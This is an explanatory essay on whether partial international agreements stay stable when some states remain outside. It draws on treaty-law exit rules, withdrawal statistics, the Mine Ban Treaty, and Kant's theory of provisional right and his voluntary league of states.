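# Can International Agreements Stay Stable When Some States Remain Outside?

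## What is a partial agreement, and in what senses can it be stable?

States make agreements to limit weapons, reduce pollution, open trade and run common bodies such as the World Health Organization. Few of these agreements include every state. A *partial agreement* is one whose members are only some of the states whose conduct affects its purpose. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is an example. More than 165 states had joined it by 2024 and given up anti-personnel landmines, but as Delval and Rogers (2026) point out, China, Russia and the United States remained outside. A treaty between two countries about a lake only they share is not partial, because no other state can spoil the lake. A state that has accepted an agreement as binding is a *member*, and any other state is a *non-member*.

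### How states join and leave

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules for how treaties affect non-members. Under Article 34, a treaty gives a non-member neither duties nor rights unless that state consents. Consent to a duty must be express and in writing (Article 35), but members may presume consent to a right until they hear otherwise (Article 36). Members can therefore give benefits to non-members quite easily but can hardly impose duties on them. A treaty provision can still come to bind non-members if it also becomes customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law (Article 38). The convention relies on custom to extend its own rules to non-members, because it is itself a partial agreement, with 118 members as of February 2026 according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Convention on the Law of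 Treaties*.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs, and the state later ratifies, which binds it. Between the two steps, the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it announces that it will not join (Vienna Convention, Article 18). If a treaty does not specify when it takes effect, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound (Article 24), so one reluctant government could delay it for all the others. Drafters often avoid this with a *minimum participation clause*, under which the agreement takes effect once a stated number or share of states has joined. The Vienna Convention's own clause required 35 states, and the convention, adopted in May 1969, did not take effect until January 1980. Once in effect, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the required number, unless its text provides otherwise (Article 55).

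Under Article 54, a member may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other members agree. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 agreements had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements in the sample had none. The usual clause requires six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties are formally stricter. The departing state must often cite "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its "supreme interests", though it decides for itself whether such events have happened.

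Under Article 56, members of a treaty without an exit clause are presumed unable to leave, unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In 1997, North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant, concluded that no member could leave. It reasoned that the drafters had left out an exit clause deliberately, since they had put one in comparable treaties of the time, and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, whatever its government decided. The UN Secretary-General reached the same conclusion under Article 54, and Denmark notified him that it did not consent to the exit. According to Helfer, North Korea appears to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee. International organizations have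 been more lenient. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority, know of no organization that refused to let a member leave, even where its founding treaty had no exit clause.

Article 62 offers a last, narrow way to leave, after a fundamental change of circumstances. The members must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if members cap the computing power used to train AI and a non-member then gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than theirs. But members that knew of capable non-members when they signed would struggle to argue that the non-members' progress was unforeseen. Finke in any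 case recommends an express right to leave on four months' notice.

Drafters face a dilemma over whether to make exit easy. Helfer (2005) argues that easy exit brings in more states and lets them promise more, since each knows it can leave a bad bargain. But easy exit also gives every member a reason not to invest much in an arrangement that its partners may soon quit.

### How often states leave

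States seldom leave multilateral treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 such treaties between 1945 and 2010, or about 29 per treaty. Over the same years, one state left while others stayed in on 572 occasions, fewer than eight for every thousand ratifications. Helfer's earlier count is much higher, at 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004, probably in part because Schmidt leaves out withdrawals that states coordinate with each other. Even on Helfer's count, only 191 of 5,416 treaties (3.5 per cent) had ever lost a member. That is about eight exits for each treaty affected, so treaties that lose any members tend to lose several.

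The record for international organizations is similar. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no rise in recent years. About half of the states that left later returned. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and many of the threats are bargaining moves. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after negotiating lower costs for itself. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members or when they are losing power. The study found no systematic link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist government.

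In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, which could break the pattern. Only six of them are formal intergovernmental organizations of the kind in the dataset, but the United States had never before left more than two such organizations in a year.

A state that leaves a treaty loses some cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a state was the first to quit a treaty, comparing how members and non-members dealt with that state before and after. In the seven years after the exit, members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it. Non-members also knew about the exit but showed no similar reaction, which suggests that the damage comes more from a broken relationship than from a general reputation for unreliability.

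None of this proves that the agreements were working, because the states most inclined to leave may never have joined, and a member that quietly ignores the rules has no need to leave.

### Membership, function and rights

A partial agreement can be stable in at least three senses. Its membership is stable if states do not leave, though economists also require that no non-member would gain by joining. Its function is stable if it still achieves its purpose. The rights under it are secure if they hold against everyone, including non-members.

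An agreement can keep its members without achieving its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, and by Finke's account none has ever used its withdrawal article, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has not lost a member either, but no state that possesses nuclear weapons has signed it, so no warheads have been removed under its terms. Only the United States has ever left the Paris Agreement on climate change, yet by September 2025 just 57 of the agreement's 194 members had submitted the national climate plans due that February.

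An agreement can also survive the loss of members. In a study of 532 organizations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals generally do not cause an organization to dissolve, though the exit of a founding member can hasten its end. Survival is a low standard, however, because an organization can keep its building and budget long after it has stopped achieving much.

The Mine Ban Treaty shows that non-members can serve an agreement's purpose even though its members have no right to require it of them. For more than two decades the United States, a non-member, behaved much like a member. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it made no new landmines, used them in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and led the world in funding demining. But the members had no right to this conduct, and in December 2025 a directive from the US defence secretary,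 Pete Hegseth, was enough to open the way to wider use. Latvia's position towards Russia was weaker still. As a member, Latvia had a right under the treaty to demand that Estonia lay no mines, but no such right against Russia, the one neighbour it feared. Immanuel Kant thought that all rights secured only among some parties have this defect, and called them provisional.

### Four kinds of non-member

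Non-members cause different kinds of problems, and some cause none. A *free-rider* benefits from other states' restraint without contributing. For example, a state that refuses to cut its emissions still benefits from the cuts other states make. A free-rider need not wish the members harm, but it leaves part of the work undone, and its example gives other states a reason to do the same. Schmidt notes that members have little incentive to respond by withholding their own contributions, because they cannot exclude one state from a public good.

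When the outsider is a *military rival*, restraint itself puts the members in danger. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a demining charity, expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Abramson describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Russia had been outside the treaty all along, but the members had changed their estimate of what it might do.

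Another kind of outsider, the *supplier or haven*, provides what the members have given up or hosts it. In late 2024 the United States announced that it would give Ukraine, a member of the mine ban treaty, mines that the treaty forbids. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this at their December meeting, since the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. A haven does similar damage when a laboratory or company moves to its territory, where the rules do not apply.

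The remaining non-members are *indifferent or excluded*. A state with no fishing fleet can ignore a fisheries agreement, and the agreement loses little. Excluding a state is riskier, because it may leave altogether instead of returning. The two researchers' figures in Good Authority include 101 suspensions from international organizations between 1939 and 2022, nearly 70 per cent of them over coups, rigged elections and similar political backsliding. Almost 80 per cent of the suspended states returned. But after African regional organizations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger over coups, the three states left the Economic Community of West African States and formed their own alliance.

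### Breadth against depth

Which states stay outside depends partly on what the agreement demands. The conventional view is that negotiators must choose between a small agreement with demanding rules and a broad one with weak rules, because each added demand leads some states to stay out. The standard example of a broad but weak agreement is the Mediterranean Plan on marine pollution. Its negotiators reached consensus by giving up any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution kept rising.

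Gilligan (2004) showed with a formal model that the dilemma depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can set their policies at different levels, the trade-off disappears, at least for the problems the model covers. A related solution is to divide the work among several institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) foresees overlapping institutions for AI, some open to all states and others limited to small like-minded groups.

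The main empirical test is *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013). It uses data on 211 environmental treaties open to every state to estimate how much each design feature raised or lowered the number of ratifications by 2006, allowing for how long each treaty had been open. Specific, quantified targets reduced the expected number of ratifications by an estimated 30 per cent (the coefficient is −0.356, and *e*^−0.356 ≈ 0.70).

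| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific, quantified targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Aid for all members | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Concerns a global public good | −45% |

Precise targets deter states from joining, while monitoring and enforcement seem not to, and aid can attract more states than the targets deter. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combines precise targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund for developing countries, and 164 states had ratified it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later paper on the world trade system, also says that the few comparisons of this kind offer little support for the conventional view.

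The result on enforcement is weaker than it looks. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they concede that many of these may be little more than nominal, which would give states no reason to fear them. They also acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, in which case the data would omit them. A bigger problem for partial agreements is that the study counts every ratification equally. A treaty ratified by a hundred states with little at stake therefore scores far better than one ratified by only the three states whose conduct decides the outcome.

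## Why did Kant hold that rights among some stay insecure until all are included?

Immanuel Kant made this argument in the *Doctrine of Right* (titled *Science of Right* in an older English translation), which appeared in February 1797 and became the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. The book deals with duties that people may rightly force one another to keep. Kant starts with what it means to own something and concludes that nobody's rights are fully settled until a lawful order covers the whole earth. Scholars cite him by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition, so 6:255 means volume 6, page 255, in any translation.

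Suppose that two states, A and B, fish the same bank far out at sea. Catches are falling, so they make a treaty. A's boats will keep north of an agreed line and B's boats south of it, and each state will stop at a yearly quota. Some years later a fleet arrives from a third state, C, which never joined the treaty, and starts to fish on both sides of the line. A and B order it to leave. (The bank has to be far out, because Kant thought that a coastal state could close the waters within range of its cannon to foreign fishermen, 6:265.)

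### From owning a thing to binding everyone

Kant recognises one right that people have simply because they are human, the right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* quotes his definition of freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", to the extent that everyone else can have the same freedom (6:237). This right already protects a person's body and whatever she is holding. Someone who wrenches an apple out of her hand interferes with her, whoever owns the apple (6:247–248).

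Ownership also protects things I am not holding. The chapter on *Private right*, in the Cambridge edition of 1996, opens by defining a thing as rightfully mine if another person would wrong me by using it without my consent (6:245). If an apple is mine, that must hold even after I have put it down and walked away. On the fishing bank, C would have a duty not to ram A's boats even if no treaty existed. But A and B also insist that C keep off the bank in winter, when their own boats are in harbour, which is a claim of ownership or something very like it.

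Kant did not think all such claims are void, because he held that ownership must be possible. If nobody could ever rightfully own usable things, he argued, freedom would forbid people to use them even where the use left everyone else equally free, and so would contradict itself (6:246). He called the principle that ownership must be possible a "permissive law", and thought it lets the first person to take something place others under a duty they would not otherwise have (6:247). The principle does not settle who owns what, or how much.

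In Section 8, Kant argues that anyone who declares a thing his own declares that everyone else must leave it alone (6:255). The owner also accepts the same duty towards what belongs to them, because he relies on a general rule. A and B drew their line with each other in mind, but by claiming the bank they declare that every other fleet in the world must leave it alone.

### Why two states cannot bind a third

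Kant says that one person's will cannot serve as a law for everyone else (6:256). He bases this on equality, which he treats as part of the innate right to freedom. Equality means that others may not bind a person to more than that person can bind them to in return (6:237–238). If A could place C under a duty just by announcing it, C would be A's subordinate. Even if the quota is exactly what the fish stock needs, A's good judgment does not give A authority over C.

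An agreement between A and B does not supply the missing authority either. Kant says in section 14 that a bilateral will is still the will of particular parties, and so is unilateral towards everyone else (6:263). The treaty gave A and B rights against each other, but neither had any authority over C to give the other. The legal result is the same under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention.

Adding members does not make rights secure until everyone has joined. In section 9, Kant imagines everyone except one man trying to oblige that man to give up a possession, and says that theirs would still be only a "one-sided or unilateral will" (6:257). If 190 states had divided the bank and only C had stayed out, they would have had no more authority over C than A and B had.

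Only a common will that includes everyone under the duty can impose it. Kant calls such a will *omnilateral* (6:259, 6:263). It does not require everyone's actual consent, so C has no veto. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant's "original contract" is an idea of reason, not a historical event. A lawmaker must ask whether a whole people could agree to a law, given a fair division of burdens, not whether they did agree (8:297). Individuals may even be forced into a lawful order they would prefer to avoid (6:256). C is therefore entitled to an equal place under common laws, but not to refuse all laws.

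The argument applies less strongly to agreements that claim nothing from outsiders. When two states each promise to keep no more than a hundred missiles, each gains a right to the other's performance, but neither imposes a duty on a third state. Yet Kant counts another party's promised act among the external things that a person can have (6:247), so he regards these rights as provisional too. They are insecure because there is no authority above the two states to determine what they promised or enforce it.

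### No judge and no assurance

Kant writes in section 44 that before there are public institutions, each party has a right to do what seems right and good to it, and no judge has the standing to decide between them (6:312). He says explicitly that people, peoples and states would be insecure against one another no matter how well disposed they were.

C might reply to A and B that its own boats fished the bank a century ago. Kant accepts the old rule that the first to arrive has the stronger right (6:259). But the rule leaves open whether one voyage is enough, whether it secures the whole bank or only the part where the nets went down, and whether a claim to the cod includes the herring. Kant thought the hardest problem in the whole subject was determining how much a first comer acquires, and of what kind (6:266). Three honest governments could answer these questions differently, and each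 would then be acting on its own answer.

Kant also argues that nobody has to keep off another's possessions unless the other gives him equal assurance of doing the same (6:255–256, 6:307). If A doesn't guarantee that it will respect C's fishing grounds, C can ask why it should respect A's. The lack of assurance also hurts the treaty's members, because C may catch the fish they leave to breed. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant goes further and says that a person or nation in a lawless condition injures its neighbours merely by being near them, since it constantly threatens them (8:349). On that view, C wrongs A and B even before its fleet starts fishing, and they wrong C in the same way.

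In a state, a legislature makes one rule for everybody, a court applies it to each case, and an executive gives each person reason to trust that the others will obey. A, B and C have no such institutions above them.

### What a provisional right allows

Kant held that without public institutions, people can acquire things only provisionally (6:264). A *provisional right* is a claim held in expectation of a lawful order and in preparation for it, and it becomes a *conclusive right* once such an order has settled and secured it (6:256–257). Kant could not treat provisional claims as worthless, because public institutions need existing claims to settle and secure. He argued that if nothing belonged to anyone even provisionally, there would be no duties of right about possessions before the state, and so no command to leave the stateless condition (6:312–313).

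The holder gets a conditional advantage. A person who is ready to enter a lawful order may rightfully resist someone who refuses to enter it and interferes with what he holds (6:257), but only as long as the other side keeps refusing (6:267). In the case of the bank, A and B may turn C's fleet back if they have offered C a place in a common arrangement, or an impartial ruling, and C has declined. Once C accepts, A and B must stop using force and submit their own claim to the ruling as well. They also lose the advantage if they are the ones who refuse.

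Somebody still has to decide whether the offer was fair. A and B could propose a quota of ten tonnes, knowing that C must reject it, and then describe C as lawless. Kant knew how readily the strong abuse this kind of argument. Europeans had defended founding colonies by force on the ground that they were bringing the inhabitants into a lawful condition, and he rejected that defence as a "veil of injustice" (6:266). But his only remedy was to establish common institutions, and the problem arises because those are missing.

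### How much force a provisional right has

Kant's statements on this point are hard to reconcile. He says that anyone who interferes with the first occupier's use of land injures him (6:251), and that even before a state exists, people have a duty to respect the way others acquire things (6:267). But he also says that no one has to refrain from encroaching on another's possessions without an assurance of the same restraint in return (6:307). Commentators disagree about whether a provisional claim wrongs the people it excludes, and whether those people must respect it before a state exists.

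In *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (2020), Hasan uses "weak provisionality" for the view that people can make rightful claims without a state and lack only the institutions that would make them secure. "Strong provisionality" is the view that making such claims without a state wrongs others. Hasan rejects both in favour of an "anticipatory" reading, on which the claims wrong nobody but are made in anticipation of a condition in which no one settles such matters alone. J. P. Messina, another commentator, grades the readings by how firmly provisional rights bind, so his "strongest" reading is not the one Hasan calls strong.

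Arthur Ripstein and Helga Varden both hold that someone who makes a provisional claim to land, before there are institutions, is trying to make law for everyone else. This wrongs them, and such a wrong cannot create a duty. Katrin Flikschuh agrees that the claim does wrong but thinks others must still respect it, because Kant's permissive law tolerates the wrong for the time being. Her reading depends on what a permissive law is. *Kant on Permissive Law* reports that the common view has long been Reinhard Brandt's, whose landmark account says that such a law provisionally permits something otherwise forbidden. Joachim Hruschka held instead that the law permits nothing forbidden but gives an innocent act, such as being first to farm a field, the power to bind other people.

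Stone and Hasan (2022), in *What Is Provisional Right?*, deny that provisional right is a special kind of right. On their reading, the phrase describes what is imperfect about an action that lacks public authorization, and Kant uses it as a step in explaining why public law is needed. The readings lead to different conclusions about the fishing bank when they are applied to states instead of individuals.

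| Reading | Do A and B wrong C by closing the bank? | Must C keep off it for now? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak provisionality | No | Yes |
| Flikschuh | Yes, but the wrong is tolerated | Yes |
| Ripstein and Varden | Yes | No |
| Stone and Hasan | No | No |

Kant's text fits none of these answers perfectly. His duty in section 16 is hard to reconcile with a "no" in the last column, but a plain "yes" leaves out his condition that the advantage ends once the other side is willing to join. This condition separates him from John Locke, in whose theory a man who works unowned land owns it whether or not he would ever submit to a court. The best summary is probably that C must keep off as long as it refuses any common arrangement, and that A and B may enforce this only while they are offering one.

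It is also unclear where a provisional right gets its force before the authority behind it exists. In *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will*, Vujeva locates the source in a united will of all, which holds as an idea of reason even in the state of nature, rather than in the permissive law or the state that people expect to form later. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, object that provisional ownership is logically impossible. If so, property cannot explain why people must leave the state of nature, and a Kantian would have to derive that duty directly from the right to freedom. Their objection does not strengthen the case for partial agreements, because if A and B have no provisional right to the bank, their treaty gives them even less of a claim against C than Kant supposed.

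### Why the circle takes in everyone

Messina has argued that property stays provisional even inside a state, and Section 15 of the *Doctrine of Right* gives that view some support. Kant first says that people can acquire things conclusively only under a civil constitution (6:264), which suggests that founding a state is enough to make property conclusive. But he later says that acquisition will always remain provisional unless the original contract extends to the whole human race (6:266).

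One way to reconcile the two passages is to say that a right can be conclusive among the people an institution includes and provisional towards everyone else. A's courts can settle conclusively which of A's captains may fish north of the line, but they cannot settle this for a captain from C, who had no part in making A's laws and does not live under them.

Kant included the whole human race because the earth is a sphere, so anyone who moves away from one neighbour eventually comes closer to another. On an endless plane, people could scatter so far apart that they never had anything to do with one another (6:262). Every person has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put them, and any land one person takes is land the others can no longer use. Kant therefore thought of all people as originally holding the earth's surface in common. He meant that nobody can take a share without affecting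 everyone else, not that an early society had pooled its land, an idea he dismissed as a fiction (6:251).

The will that authorizes ownership must therefore unite all who *can* come into practical relations with one another (6:263), whether or not they have met. When A and B made their treaty, C may have had no ship able to reach the bank, so the treaty would have looked complete. In Kant's view, it already left C out. Better ships then made it a partial agreement, although its wording stayed the same.

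On Kant's view, making rights secure requires including more parties than making an agreement work does. Even if two countries share a lake that no one else can reach, Kant would call their title to it provisional, because the rest of humanity has never been party to an order that assigned it to them. This worry seems strange for a lake, but less so for the open sea or the atmosphere, where latecomers may find that the first few states have already divided everything.

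Kant divides public law into three levels because people affect each other within states, between states, and as individuals across borders (6:311). The *right of a state* governs people who live under one government. The *right of nations* governs relations between states. *Cosmopolitan right* governs the relations of states and individuals with foreigners, and it is modest. A foreigner may approach another people and offer to trade without being treated as an enemy (6:352). That people may send him away, as long as this does not destroy him (8:358).

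All three levels of right apply on the fishing bank. A captain from A holds a licence under A's domestic law, and the line that keeps B's boats away from her falls under the right of nations. If a storm drives a trawler from C towards A's harbour, cosmopolitan right forbids A to send the crew back out to drown. The captain's licence protects her against her compatriots and, through the treaty, gives her some protection against B, but it gives her none against C. A gap in the law between states therefore weakens a right that she holds as a private citizen.

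### Whether a partial order must collapse

In section 43 Kant concludes from this dependence that if freedom under law is missing at any one of the three levels, the framework of the others "is unavoidably undermined and must finally collapse" (6:311). Here he merges a moral claim, that rights secured only among some are provisional, with a prediction that the arrangement protecting those rights will collapse. His arguments for the two claims differ greatly in strength.

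The moral claim follows from the steps about authority, judgement and assurance, and it doesn't depend on evidence about how anyone behaves. Even if C kept its fleet at home out of courtesy, A and B would still have no authority over C, and C could change its policy at any time, as the United States did on landmines. Anyone who rejects the claim has to reject one of its premises. One can deny, with Locke, that private persons need a common authority before they can bind others, or deny that the mere possibility of contact means all of humanity must be included.

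Section 43 offers hardly any argument for the prediction of collapse beyond the remark that the earth's surface is closed. Kant comes closest to one in a note to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where he says that if even one party can physically affect the others while remaining in a state of nature towards them, a condition of war comes with it (8:349). But by a condition of war he means a standing threat, which can exist without any fighting (8:348–349). Three states with no common court are in that condition by definition. The prediction also requires that somebody will sooner or later carry out the threat and that the existing arrangement will not survive it.

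Some of Kant's other writings help fill this gap. In a 1784 essay on universal history, he argued that no people can perfect its own constitution until states have lawful relations with each other (8:24). He also argued that states that devote all their strength to expansion have little left for the slow education of their citizens (8:26). The *Doctrine of Right* adds that ships carry trouble from one coast to another, so that violence in one place is felt all over the globe (6:353). These are causal claims that experience could support or refute.

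On the fishing bank, C might take so many fish that the quotas no longer protect the stock. A's captains would then see no point in leaving cod for C, and they would press their government to raise the limit. B would follow. The states would next stop respecting the line, because all the remaining fish would be on one side of it, and the captain's licence would let her fish only where no fish are left. Yet if C sends only two boats a year, none of this need happen, and the treaty could last for generations. The size and conduct of C's fleet determine which outcome occurs, but not whether the members' rights are provisional.

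History gives little support to the literal prediction. More than two centuries have passed without a universal order that can settle disputes between states as a court settles disputes between citizens, and domestic courts in many countries have kept deciding who owns what. Partial treaties sometimes lose members because of a state outside them, as the Mine Ban Treaty did after Russia invaded Ukraine, but most of that treaty's members stayed. A defender of Kant can reply that "finally" sets no date, but this makes the prediction almost impossible to test. A more charitable reading emphasizes the image of a building, which can stand for a long time on bad foundations. Kant would then mean that a partial order has nothing to keep it from collapsing, and the timing would depend on events.

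Kant's own conclusion about states is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading. In section 61, he says that whatever states acquire or keep by war is merely provisional, and that their rights can become conclusive only in a universal association of states, comparable to the union that turns a people into a state (6:350). He adds that such an association would be too large to govern or to protect its members, while several separate ones would bring back the condition of war. He therefore calls perpetual peace an unachievable idea. If every incomplete order must fall and a complete one is unachievable, then every state will fall whatever anyone does, and there would be little point in the alliances he goes on to recommend. But he says that states can continually approach the idea without ever reaching it, which makes sense only if a partial order can be more or less secure. That left room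 for the voluntary league of states that he proposed in place of a world state.

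## Does Kant's argument rule out a league of only some states?

Kant did not think his argument ruled out a league of only some states. He recommended one that a few states would start and that others could join or leave as they liked. This is hard to reconcile with his view that rights stay provisional until a lawful order includes everyone, and readers have argued about it ever since.

### What Kant proposed

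In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that each state may, for its own security, demand that its neighbours join it in something like a civil constitution (8:354). He proposes a "pacific federation" rather than the world state that his argument about property might lead one to expect. The federation aims to end all wars, unlike a peace treaty, which ends only one. It would gain no power over its members, who would not have to submit to public laws or to force (8:356).

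Kant's federation can start with one state. If by good fortune a "powerful and enlightened people" forms a republic, other states can join it, and the union can spread through further associations (8:356). Kant expected republics to be peaceful, because citizens who had to approve a war would also have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage (8:351). He refers to those who join the republic as "other states" rather than "other republics", so the league is apparently open to governments of any type.

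On the next page he seems to take this back. He says that, according to reason, states can escape lawlessness only by accepting binding public laws and forming a growing state of peoples that would eventually include everyone. But because states do not want this, there can be only the "negative surrogate" of a lasting and expanding league in place of a world republic, with a constant risk that hostility will break out again (8:357).

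The *Doctrine of Right* contains the same tension. Section 54 calls for a league without sovereign authority, which any member can renounce at any time and which must therefore be renewed now and then (6:344). Section 61 describes a "permanent congress of states" that any neighbouring state may join. Despite the name, its members can dissolve it whenever they like, and Kant contrasts it with the American union, whose constitution rules this out (6:351). His example is the assembly of the Dutch States General at The Hague, where ministers of most European courts took complaints about attacks in the first half of the eighteenth century. Kant says the practice did not last and the law of nations survived only in books. Yet Section 61 also makes the rights of states provisional until a universal union exists (6:350).

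### A first step or the final form?

On the usual reading, Kant lowered his demand from a world republic to a league because states would accept nothing more. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, notes that this would be odd, since Kant attacked other writers for trimming duties to fit what seemed practical. She argues that he never gave up the goal of a state of states and changed only his view of how to reach it. In 1784 he had wanted a federation with the power to enforce common laws on its members (8:24). By 1795 the French republic was absorbing its neighbours by force, and many of their inhabitants did not feel liberated. Kleingeld tentatively suggests that this changed his mind. On her reading, states should first form a league voluntarily and later choose to give it powers.

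Kleingeld's reading fits the wording of the "surrogate" passage well. Kant writes that states reject a world republic "according to their conception of international right", which leaves open that they may come to a better conception. He also hopes that peaceful contact between distant peoples will eventually come under public laws and bring humanity closer to a cosmopolitan constitution (8:358). But he never explains how a league would acquire powers, and Kleingeld concedes that the league's contribution to further progress is unclear. Since Kant thought a universal state of states would be too large to govern, states will have only a league, or something slightly stronger, for the foreseeable future.

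Kjartan Koch Mikalsen defends the league as the right form in itself because states differ too much from individuals for the same remedy to suit both. Kant gives this view some support. He says that a state has a superior who makes the law and a people who obey it, so many peoples within one state would become a single people, leaving no separate states whose relations needed regulating (8:354).

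This argument is weaker than it looks. *Kant's World-State Ideal and its Provisional Surrogates* (Telegdi-Csetri, 2016) sets out a reply by the German philosopher Otfried Höffe, who thinks a minimal state of states could leave its members as the primary lawgivers. Kant knew of a similar arrangement, since he mentions the American federation. He also calls the league a "negative surrogate", which would be a strange name for an arrangement he thought ideal.

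Jürgen Habermas found the proposal incoherent because Kant wants the league to last but allows no law that would bind its members to it. Its permanence therefore has to depend on each government's sense of moral obligation. Kant saw this difficulty and wrote that if a state declares there will be no war between itself and others, but recognises no lawgiver above them, it is unclear what its confidence in its own rights could rest on, unless a free federation takes the place of the civil compact (8:356). Habermas's criticism is decisive against the claim that a voluntary league makes rights secure, but Kant did not claim this, and he warned that war could return at any time. Höffe concludes, more moderately, that because the league has no enforcement power, it establishes right only provisionally and for a period of transition.

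B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think that Kant had changed his position by 1797, and that the *Doctrine of Right* requires a "juridical state of states" backed by public law. Their best evidence is section 61, which calls the universal union a state of peoples (6:350). But Kant then says that only a dissolvable congress can realise the idea of a public right of nations (6:351). Their reading holds only if this congress is a separate and lesser institution, and Kant's text does not clearly distinguish it from the union.

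Höffe's view of the league probably needs the fewest assumptions. On his view, a league can be worth having and still leave rights unsettled, as Kant's account of provisional right would suggest. The other readers disagree about what a league lacks and whether anything better could replace it. None of their readings implies that states must wait for every other state before starting a league.

### Why members may not force others to join

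Kant thought that individuals without a state may force one another into one. In a note to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he says that I can "require" ("compel" in an older English translation) a neighbour in the state of nature either to enter a common civil condition with me or to move away (8:349). The note covers peoples as well as persons, and a people can hardly move away, so it seems to give members of a league a right to force their neighbours to join.

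A few pages later, Kant exempts states. He says they already have an internal legal constitution and have therefore "outgrown" being coerced by others into a wider one based on those others' idea of right (8:355–356). He puts this more plainly in his drafts, where he says states may resist such coercion because public right already exists within them, whereas none exists among stateless individuals (23:168).

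Kleingeld explains the difference by political autonomy, the capacity of citizens to make their own laws together. A person in the state of nature has no political autonomy to lose, but if states A and B force state C into a federation, they override people who already have a common legal order. She extends the point to despotisms, whose subjects may well want to be rid of their ruler without wanting to join this particular federation. She compares forcing them to join to a state rescuing a woman from an abusive marriage and then marrying her to a kinder man without asking her. For the same reason, she rejects a proposal that the great powers, or the nuclear powers, agree on a world state and compel the other nations to join.

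Kant had encountered a version of that proposal. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian baron in the French National Assembly, wanted France to expand by conquest into a universal republic. Telegdi-Csetri notes that Kant would have preferred to leave states in their existing lawless condition. Kant thought a single power that absorbed all the others would lead to "soulless despotism" (8:367).

The exemption protects a non-member such as C from absorption, but C's refusal to join can still do harm, because its own courts cannot settle who may fish the bank. Höffe makes this objection when he says that order inside a state does not amount to sovereignty outside it unless there is also order between states. The despotic case is also harder than Kleingeld's comparison suggests. A despot's subjects have agreed neither to join the federation nor to stay out, and the refusal that the members have to respect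 is the despot's.

Section 55 of the *Doctrine of Right* appears to allow coercion, since it mentions that free states in the state of nature may go to war, perhaps to bring about a condition closer to a rightful one (6:344). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to imply that states can be forced into membership. But the remark is a parenthesis, and section 54 lets any member renounce the league at any time, so a state forced to join could then leave. Forced membership would make sense only in a federation that can stop its members from leaving, and Kleingeld's objection to coercion is strongest against forcing states into that kind of federation.

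### The unjust enemy

Members may still defend themselves against a state outside the league, and Kant understood this right broadly. He held that in the state of nature, a state may strike first at a neighbour that is preparing for war, or even at one that has done nothing hostile but has become menacing by gaining territory (6:346). Two years earlier he was more cautious about the second case, arguing that a state that openly announced such a policy would bring on the danger it feared (8:384).

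Kant goes furthest in section 60, on the *unjust enemy*, which he defines as a state whose publicly expressed will, in words or deeds, reveals a principle that would make peace among nations impossible if every state followed it. His example is breaking public treaties. He holds that this threatens the freedom of all states, and he calls on them to unite and take away the offender's power to continue it. They may use only permissible means, but to whatever degree they can. They may not divide up the country, because its people keep their right to form a state, but they may make them adopt a constitution less favourable to war (6:349).

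By this definition, staying out of a treaty does not make a state an unjust enemy. A non-member has made no promise to break, so the definition fits a cheating member better than a state that openly declined to join. C might qualify if it showed that it would never accept any peaceful settlement with anyone, because a world of such states could have no peace. Turning down one league, or one proposed division of a fishing bank, does not show that. This is an inference from the definition, since Kant does not say how it applies to states that decline to join a league.

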